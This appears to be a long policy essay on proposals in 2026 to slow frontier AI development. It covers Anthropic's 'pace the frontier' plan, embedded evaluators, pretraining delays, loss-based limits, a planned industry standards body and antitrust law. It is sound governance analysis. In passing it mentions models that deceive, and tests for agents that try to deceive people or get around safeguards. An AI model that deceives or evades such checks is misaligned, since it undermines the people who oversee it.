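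One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A model writes code and runs experiments that lead to a better model, which does the same work faster, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. Amodei feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

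Some evidence for this came in November, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The finding supports Amodei's worry but also means his own company was contributing to the problem.

People had proposed slowing AI since at least 2023. Amodei said he had not agreed with them then because the models of the time could not meaningfully deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers had little to study. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

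A less flattering explanation for the change is that Anthropic's commercial position had improved. In 2023 it was well behind OpenAI. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 it was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters in a row. Both explanations fit the dates, but the summer's incidents would have been just as good a reason for caution if Anthropic had still been behind.

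The essay proposed three steps. In the first, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to this step, and Amodei asked governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

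In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support because of competition law. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

The step Anthropic took alone does not slow the company down, since evaluators observe and report but do not decide how fast it moves. It is still a sensible place to start, because companies that agreed to slow down would soon suspect each other of cheating, and someone inside each company would have to be able to check.

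### Those who left and those who agreed

A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building these systems believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind, also gave a warning.

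Trent found the timing suspicious and wrote that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already inside it. But a researcher who resigns has little to gain from protecting those companies, and in November Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Coxon's resignation does not show that the danger is real, but it makes it harder to believe that Anthropic invented the fear to sell something, particularly since Hubinger, who stayed, shared it.

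Amodei's competitors agreed with him within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators employee-like access too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman also told employees that OpenAI was considering slower development. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the call more cautiously, according to Goertzel (2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*).

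The companies just behind Anthropic would have had good reason to object to a plan that only kept it in first place. Their support suggests that they feared the technology, shared an interest in holding off companies further back, or both. Mistral had the second explanation in mind. It fits OpenAI and Google better than Musk's xAI, which was not among the three market leaders and had less of a position to protect. Musk had also been warning about AI for years.

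Agreeing in public cost these companies nothing, since none of them had said how much it would slow down or when.

### Does slowing down freeze the ranking?

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To someone who already suspects Anthropic, this may sound like an admission that it means to keep its lead. More charitably, he may have been reassuring companies that they would not lose out to each other by taking part, as anyone proposing such an agreement must. On either reading, the participating companies would keep their positions.

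A company that wants to slow down without losing first place needs the others to slow down as well. In an invented example, a leader is 12 units of capability ahead of a follower, and both gain 1 unit a month. If only the leader halves its pace, the follower gains half a unit a month on it and catches up in 24 months. If both halve their pace, the gap stays at 12 units.

Commenting on Amodei's essay, the Canadian writer Stephen Downes quoted an earlier statement, apparently from Anthropic, that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. This is a reasonable safety argument, because the world gains little if a less careful company takes the lead, but a company that mainly wanted to stay in front would also make it.

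But the follower in the example was not catching up before the slowdown either, so halving both companies' pace would not widen the gap. The follower would need 24 months instead of 12 to reach the leader's present level, and the leader would be the only one of the two selling what its present model can do for twice as long. A follower that had been gaining, as Mensch says Mistral is, would lose more.

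Recursive self-improvement could widen the leaders' advantage, since it lets a company with better models improve them faster. Suppose the leader is at 100 and the follower at 88, and each improves by 5% a month. After a year they are at about 180 and 158, and the gap has grown from 12 units to nearly 22. If both were limited to 1 unit a month, the gap would stay at 12. If Amodei is right about what is happening to AI research, a general slowdown might leave followers closer to the leaders than they would otherwise be. Mistral's fear makes most sense if progress is steady, or if followers can copy the leaders cheaply enough to keep gaining on them.

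### Whom the proposals would bind

The September essay addressed frontier companies in democratic countries. Mistral is based in one, France, but might not count as a frontier company because it is behind the leaders. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei published a sequel on 30 November with an outline for American legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

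The effect then depends heavily on how the rule defines "near". Suppose it covers any company within 4 units of the leader, and the leader has halved its pace. A follower 12 units behind could continue at full speed and would come within 4 units after 16 months. The rule would then apply to it, and it would stay 4 units behind as long as both kept to the slower pace. A company like Mistral would benefit from the slowdown for more than a year and have grounds for complaint after that.

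How lawmakers identify a frontier company also matters. Laws sometimes use training compute, but in early December the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A law that applied only above 10^26 operations would miss most of the models Anthropic released that year, even though Anthropic was asking for the law. A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to measure but would at least cover Anthropic, the leading company.

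Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, built the outline on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they had licensed, would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
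3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The government would stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

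The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, and it would probably affect the leading company most. The leader would have to wait two or three months before using its new model for research, while a company whose new model only matches what others already have could argue that the model is not significantly more capable.

The effect of the fifth principle is harder to predict. Suppose the leader reaches one of the capability levels a year before the follower and spends six months developing the safeguards it needs to go further. If the leader has published its methods and the follower can adopt them in one month, the leader's advantage shrinks from twelve months to seven. If the follower has to work them out itself and takes nine months, the advantage grows to fifteen. Amodei expects safety methods to spread, and writes that other companies can adopt them once someone has published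 them. A law could ensure this by requiring companies to publish their methods, at least those that would not help an attacker.

Amodei also said, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. An incumbent designing regulation for its own benefit would probably want one national law that overrides stricter state laws and gives it a defence in court. Amodei's positions are therefore some of the best evidence against the claim that Anthropic designed the rules to favour itself. The rules could still have that effect, because a patchwork of state laws is hardest on companies with few lawyers.

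The power to block training inside a company also counts against the accusation, because it would give officials control over the leading company's most valuable activity before there was a product to sell. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supported this power in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland expected officials to make contested decisions because the science of risk assessment is poor, but still thought this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

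### Evaluators, share sales and new models

Anthropic at least partly kept its promise about evaluators. After the September essay, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced that the company would take in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also began publishing figures on how much of its research AI carried out, how well it oversaw its agents and how it divided its computing power. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, and according to Amodei it had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

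METR's report of 5 November shows the extent of the access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, including the awkward finding that Anthropic's models were improving much faster. But Anthropic could remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered.

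In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a summary of his argument, Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison with banking. Bank supervisors have influence because a government can impose serious penalties on the bank, and METR had no such power behind it. The November outline would partly meet the objection by making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block a model. Until a legislature adopts something like it, a company risks only embarrassment if its evaluators' findings are unfavorable.

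Evaluators probably cost Anthropic little money, although they may have hurt its reputation somewhat. The two leading companies' decisions about selling shares involved far more money. OpenAI delayed access to a very large amount of money by postponing its stock market listing. If it did so out of concern about safety, this was among the most expensive safety measures either company took. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's reason, however, and companies also postpone listings when they expect a poor price.

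Karpf remarked in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company completed the largest initial public offering on record on 19 November, raising $81 billion. That much money can pay for security and alignment research, but it can also pay for much faster development, and a listed company answers to shareholders, who generally want new products.

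Amodei has a reason besides profit for wanting Anthropic to stay ahead, which he calls the "race to the top". When a successful company adopts a responsible practice, it attracts recruits and customers, and its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. In the November essay he admitted that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, replied that its lead draws others into the race to build superintelligence, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that second place would work to some extent. He may well believe his theory, but it lets Anthropic treat nearly anything that keeps it ahead as a contribution to safety.

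Both companies kept releasing new models during the autumn. In the week before the September essay, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, and later that month it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman also pledged at the United Nations to slow down. Less than two months after the cancellation, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and had another, unreleased model in its laboratory. The cancellation cost OpenAI sales for a few weeks and shows that it would hold back a product it thought unsafe, but not that it had slowed its development in general.

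Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a METR report of 20 November, found that public models were still improving quickly at the skills used in AI research. Ten weeks after industry leaders had agreed to pace frontier development, outsiders could not yet see any slowdown in the models on sale. This is weak evidence that the companies ignored their promises, because they may have trained some of those models largely before September.

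### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November Amodei announced several measures Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. He called them experiments, according to Parekh, and did not promise to make them permanent. Some burdened the company much more than others.

The step that made headlines was Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would be longer if the work was not finished by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he called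 six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland's estimate was much lower. According to the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. A company that discovers a better method in December can use it in the training run that starts in January, and the resulting improvement makes up for most of the lost time.

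One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one model and was using its computers for the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Four days later the company published a chart that makes this seem possible. It includes an unreleased model from November which, 机器之心 noted, was a large improvement on earlier ones in pretraining and well above Fable 5.2 in general ability. Anthropic therefore had a strong new model to work on during the delay, and gave up less than it would have without one. This does not show that the pause was fake, and another reader thought that an employee would expose it if it were. The delay also did not interrupt sales, since the existing models remained available, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) pointed out.

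Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times took the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. A company that waited 90 days while its competitors waited none would fall behind. But two weeks is still a modest commitment for judging Anthropic's sincerity, which depends on what it does before a law forces its competitors to do the same.

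The shorter wait may still have more effect than the longer delay. Lifland's group compared the measures using two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
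| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and the second row depends on the wait applying to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland called generous. The wait has more effect than a single pretraining delay because it recurs. Each new model starts contributing to research two weeks late, which delays the next model, and the delays add up. For the same reason, Anthropic would lose more from this step the longer it kept it up, and more still if its competitors did not copy it.

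The transfer of staff was probably the biggest sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that make its models more capable, to alignment, security and safeguards, and Nolan reported that they would stay there indefinitely. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior people on those teams. Such researchers are hard to replace, and a company cannot easily make up the months they spend on other work. But some of the work also benefits Anthropic commercially. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which any company with valuable secrets would want to do, and customers prefer models that follow instructions.

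Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Parekh, the pause will last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that screen requests to a model for signs of misuse. The company has finished a much better model but isn't selling it, so it is losing revenue, and the loss will grow each month. It can still use the model itself after the 14 days are over, although it had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does little to slow recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. It also keeps competitors from using the model, which they might have done in their own research.

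Investors did not seem to expect these steps to cost much. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They had fallen below the offer price the week before and may have been recovering anyway, so one morning's trading is weak evidence. Still, the rise fits the view that a reputation for safety is worth money to Anthropic, in which case some of these steps may pay for themselves.

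### Measuring the pace

To agree on limits, companies need something to measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss and suggested using it as the measure. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point the model gives a probability p to the word or part of a word that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p over the text. If the model typically gives the right answer a probability of one in eight, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.1.

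Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but wrote that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One was that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write software or solve scientific problems by getting rewards for good attempts. A developer could keep to a limit on loss and still make its models far more capable in that stage.

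Publishing the curve put Anthropic at some disadvantage, because companies normally guard these figures closely and a competitor can learn from them how well Anthropic's methods are working. Investors also learned from the curve, two weeks after the share sale, that the company had a much stronger model in reserve.

A common limit would affect the ranking differently from an agreement to halve everyone's pace. If the leader is again 12 units ahead and the limit is set at its present level, the leader stops there until it can meet the milestone. The follower continues at 1 unit a month and catches up after a year if the leader is still waiting. The follower would then need to meet the milestone too, but it would have closed the gap without having to slow down. Mistral should prefer this to a general reduction in speed, provided that a smaller company can reach the milestone and that its competitors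 don't decide whether it has.

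## The standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already planning a body that might decide whether a developer had met such a milestone. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one supervised by the American government. By late September, the three companies intended to start the body without the government.

### From July to September

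In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most capable models before release. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether agents tried to deceive people or get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

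Hassabis had a reason for wanting this that was unrelated to competitors. In June the government suddenly used export controls against Anthropic's two strongest models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no rules to follow. He called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A company that expects officials to intervene anyway may prefer a known procedure, even if it is demanding.

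The other two companies had also asked for government involvement. Amodei wanted an agency like the US aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's plan of 2 June, which would have strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The plan would also have turned several states' AI laws into a federal law and then stopped states from making their own. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), all three chief executives wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. A French company could fairly object to that, whatever it thought of their motives.

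Hassabis's idea was popular for a while. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive and David Sacks among its supporters. Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had generally opposed regulating technology. The White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

That proposal stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese journalist 李, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

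On 13 September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had started talking before Amodei's essay. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, the day of Mistral's statement, and credited Hassabis with the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the talks had gone on for weeks, according to 新浪财经's *OpenAI称正与Anthropic和谷歌合作应对AI安全问* (2026). Mistral could therefore have known about the talks when it made its accusation, but it probably knew little about what the companies were planning.

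*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published by The Information on 24 September, gave more details from unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, and had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had not published a charter, and as of early December they do not appear to have launched the body.

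The order of events suggests that the companies did not set out to regulate themselves. Each had first asked for a stronger government role and did not get it, partly because other technology companies objected. But they chose to go ahead without the government when they could have waited for it.

### What FINRA does

Hassabis took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerages, the firms that buy and sell shares for customers. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes and enforces rules, licenses people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on its board.

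The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can ban individual brokers. Expulsion is a severe penalty because American law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to be a member.

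The AI plan changed considerably between July and September:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly the industry | Not announced, presumably the founders |
| Board | More public than industry members | Mostly independent, with industry, government and open-source members | Not settled |
| Supervision | SEC | Federal government | None |
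| Participation | Compulsory for nearly all brokerages | Voluntary, later compulsory for release in the United States | Voluntary |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the American market | None announced |

The loss of federal supervision matters most, because much of FINRA's power comes from the law. A voluntary body can withhold approval from a model, but the developer can release it anyway. Without an agency like the SEC overseeing it, an outsider who thinks a standard is unfair can appeal only to the body itself or a court. The Standards Authority would therefore have less control over its members than FINRA does, and would be less accountable to everyone else.

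FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that pay its bills over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them now and then than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but didn't use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG works for law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but even if only half of those firms deserved the label, it would be hard to explain why FINRA gave it to none.

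These complaints are that a regulator is too lenient with its members, while Mistral's was that rules would be too hard on competitors. A regulator can do both, as in Bennett's example, because a large firm can treat a fine as a running cost while a small one may not survive it. An AI body with no agency like the SEC overseeing it would be at least as likely to be lenient with the companies that founded it.

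### Who would write the tests and choose the testers

Hassabis wanted the body to develop its first tests in consultation with the frontier developers. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that companies could not tune their models to pass. Until then, the consulted companies would know more about the tests than anyone else. Consulting them makes practical sense because they also know the most about what their models can do, but Mistral would have good reason to object if the arrangement lasted.

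The September plan would give the founders a different kind of advantage. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the body would turn developers' voluntary safety promises into detailed standards. The founders would then have less to change than their competitors. This is some of the best support for Mistral's claim that incumbents would write rules to suit themselves. But anyone drafting standards in a hurry would start from existing practice, so a better test of the companies' intentions would be whether the body adopted any standard that one of the founders did not yet meet.

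The Standards Authority would also write rules for reporting incidents and decide what qualifications independent auditors need. Reporting rules might have shortened the months that RubyGems and Australia waited to learn about OpenAI's agents. Brundage (2026) wrote in a paper on auditing frontier AI that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Competent auditors would help, but a body controlled by the companies could set qualifications that excluded auditors it found troublesome, and an auditor who depended on its approval might hesitate to criticise the companies.

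The working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but 李 reports that some members doubted CAISI had the resources to keep up, and that nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. If the Standards Authority wrote the tests, ran them and approved the people checking the results, its founders would have influence at every stage. Having CAISI or independent auditors run the tests would at least mean that somebody else could notice when a standard was too easy.

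The people the companies were considering were not obviously their allies. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who was a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界. Other candidates for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. One possible scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which had published unwelcome findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic. Another, Paul Christiano, advised CAISI but also sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not yet contacted some of the people they were considering.

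Respected people could resist pressure better than unknown ones, but how long they could do so would depend on who could dismiss them and who controlled the budget, neither of which was public. Barnes's candidacy also shows how small the field is, because METR is the kind of organisation that might want the body's approval as an auditor.

### Could Mistral join, or be bound?

Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any organisation whose model scored above a threshold as a frontier developer, whatever its country and whether or not it published its weights. Everyone below the threshold would be exempt. Mistral's inclusion would therefore depend on its models' scores rather than on an application for membership. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action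 on AI safety* gave only one reason for a foreign company to submit to an American body: it would eventually need to pass the tests to sell in the United States. That requirement would apply to Mistral once its models scored above the threshold.

The rules for the Standards Authority were much less clear. It would decide which models counted as frontier models, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, but the companies were still discussing who could be a member. 李 reports that the companies did not expect to include Meta, or many developers of open models, in the first round of assessments. Mistral, still behind the leaders, would probably be left out too. Some people in the industry feared that developers of open models would have trouble helping to write the standards.

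If Mistral were left out at the start, it would not have to comply yet, but it might have no say in standards it would have to meet later. This is a stronger complaint than the claim that the body would burden Mistral immediately. The companies could largely address this complaint by giving votes to developers that expect to reach the threshold in the next year or two. Hassabis's board had places for open-source representatives, but the reports on the Standards Authority do not mention any.

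The effect on Mistral also depends on whether the threshold moves. Hassabis wanted the body to update its benchmarks regularly to keep pace with AI's abilities. If the threshold rose as fast as the best models improved, a company that stayed a year behind might never reach it. That would benefit Mistral and be hard to explain as a scheme to burden smaller companies. It would make less sense for safety, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears. Hassabis warned that such abilities could be in open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. A body that took his warning seriously would need a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities, and Mistral would eventually reach it.

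Hassabis expected developers to work with the body to correct critical weaknesses found after release. Developers of open models cannot correct copies that others already hold, a problem the founders mostly do not have. A standard could account for this by requiring stricter testing before the weights were released, and developers of open models would be best able to say what was workable.

Kahn thought the body might set standards for the whole world, much as many countries rely on the American drug regulator's decisions. Mistral's sales at home are probably safer from such standards than its sales in the United States. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expected governments in Brussels, London and elsewhere to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards.

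Joining would carry risks as well. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Mistral would also have to trust an organisation funded by its competitors with its unreleased models.

### The case for and against self-regulation

The main argument for using the industry's money and staff is that there are few alternatives. Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and people who understand such models, most of whom work for the companies. At CAISI, the government's own center, director Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked at Anthropic, and it will have trouble finding qualified people if it rejects them for such connections.

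An industry body could also begin work before Congress passed a law, and might get better access to models. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers now let outsiders examine models at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The founders could promise better access from the start, but they could also withdraw it. If the body is voluntary, a company that disliked its findings could leave and stop funding it.

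Credit ratings show the risk of a body depending on the companies it judges. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies and banks that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, so an agency had a reason to give generous ratings to keep its customers. A single AI standards body would still depend on the companies it judged, although developers could not switch to a more lenient one.

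Nguyen and colleagues proposed that the AI industry pay nothing towards writing the standards. The companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, and independent institutions would carry out the tests. The companies would also sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to access, so that they could not quietly stop providing either. This would keep most of the benefit of the industry's money while removing the part that Mistral had most reason to fear, but it would still be difficult to find someone else to pay for the standards.

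Several prominent people thought no voluntary scheme would be enough. Stan reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said so in September, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the industry for policing itself. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for "binding international safety rules" and that the head of the Canadian company Cohere had accused the American developers of forming a "cartel". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted independent audits and a clear plan for making the scheme compulsory.

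Gates's objection is compatible with an industry body as a first step. The greater danger is that politicians would treat it as a substitute for a law. The three companies and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum, which has similar aims. According to 李, one person who had worked with the forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting up yet another organisation.

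*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a compulsory alternative. A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could not later lower them. Gates and Sanders would presumably prefer this to the Standards Authority. Mistral might not, since a compulsory standard could bind it without its consent. But Mistral's competitors could only advise on the rules, and an official could reject their advice.

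## The request for an antitrust exemption and the lawsuit against the companies

Starting a standards body without the government also creates a legal problem for its founders, because American antitrust law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Frontier developers could legally slow down together if Congress ordered it, but if they agreed to do so privately, customers, states or the federal government could sue them. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in his September essay. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had already agreed to slow down.

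### Why rivals would want to slow down together

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each earn 8 if both take their time and 5 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 5 instead of 8.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this explains why no developer paused in 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. No company could be confident that the others would follow. That can't be the whole explanation, since Amodei has said he saw little use in a pause at the time. Anthropic's waiting period for new models is better evidence, because it was much shorter than the one Anthropic wanted a law to impose on everyone.

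A binding agreement to slow down would solve the problem. But two shops that both want to charge more are in the same position, and antitrust law exists to keep them from agreeing to raise prices at their customers' expense. Cooperation between AI developers may benefit the public, but only if the slower pace prevents enough harm to make up for the weaker competition.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

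Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harm, an approach called the rule of reason. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, are illegal per se, which means a court will not consider the reasons for them. If the only two bakeries in a town shared a delivery van, a court would weigh the effects, but if they agreed to bake 500 loaves a day each instead of 700, they would probably be breaking the law, even if they only wanted to reduce waste.

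In a longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead counts limits on developing, making or selling a product as limits on output. By that definition, an agreement to improve AI models more slowly is much like the bakers' agreement, but the developers could still sell as much as they liked of their existing models, so customers would lose quality rather than quantity. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to types of arrangements they have little experience with, and a joint slowdown in AI would be new to them.

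Escaping the per se rule might not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more generous to AI developers, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a collapsing bridge also hurts people who never hired the engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale.

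### Findings, tests and a maximum pace

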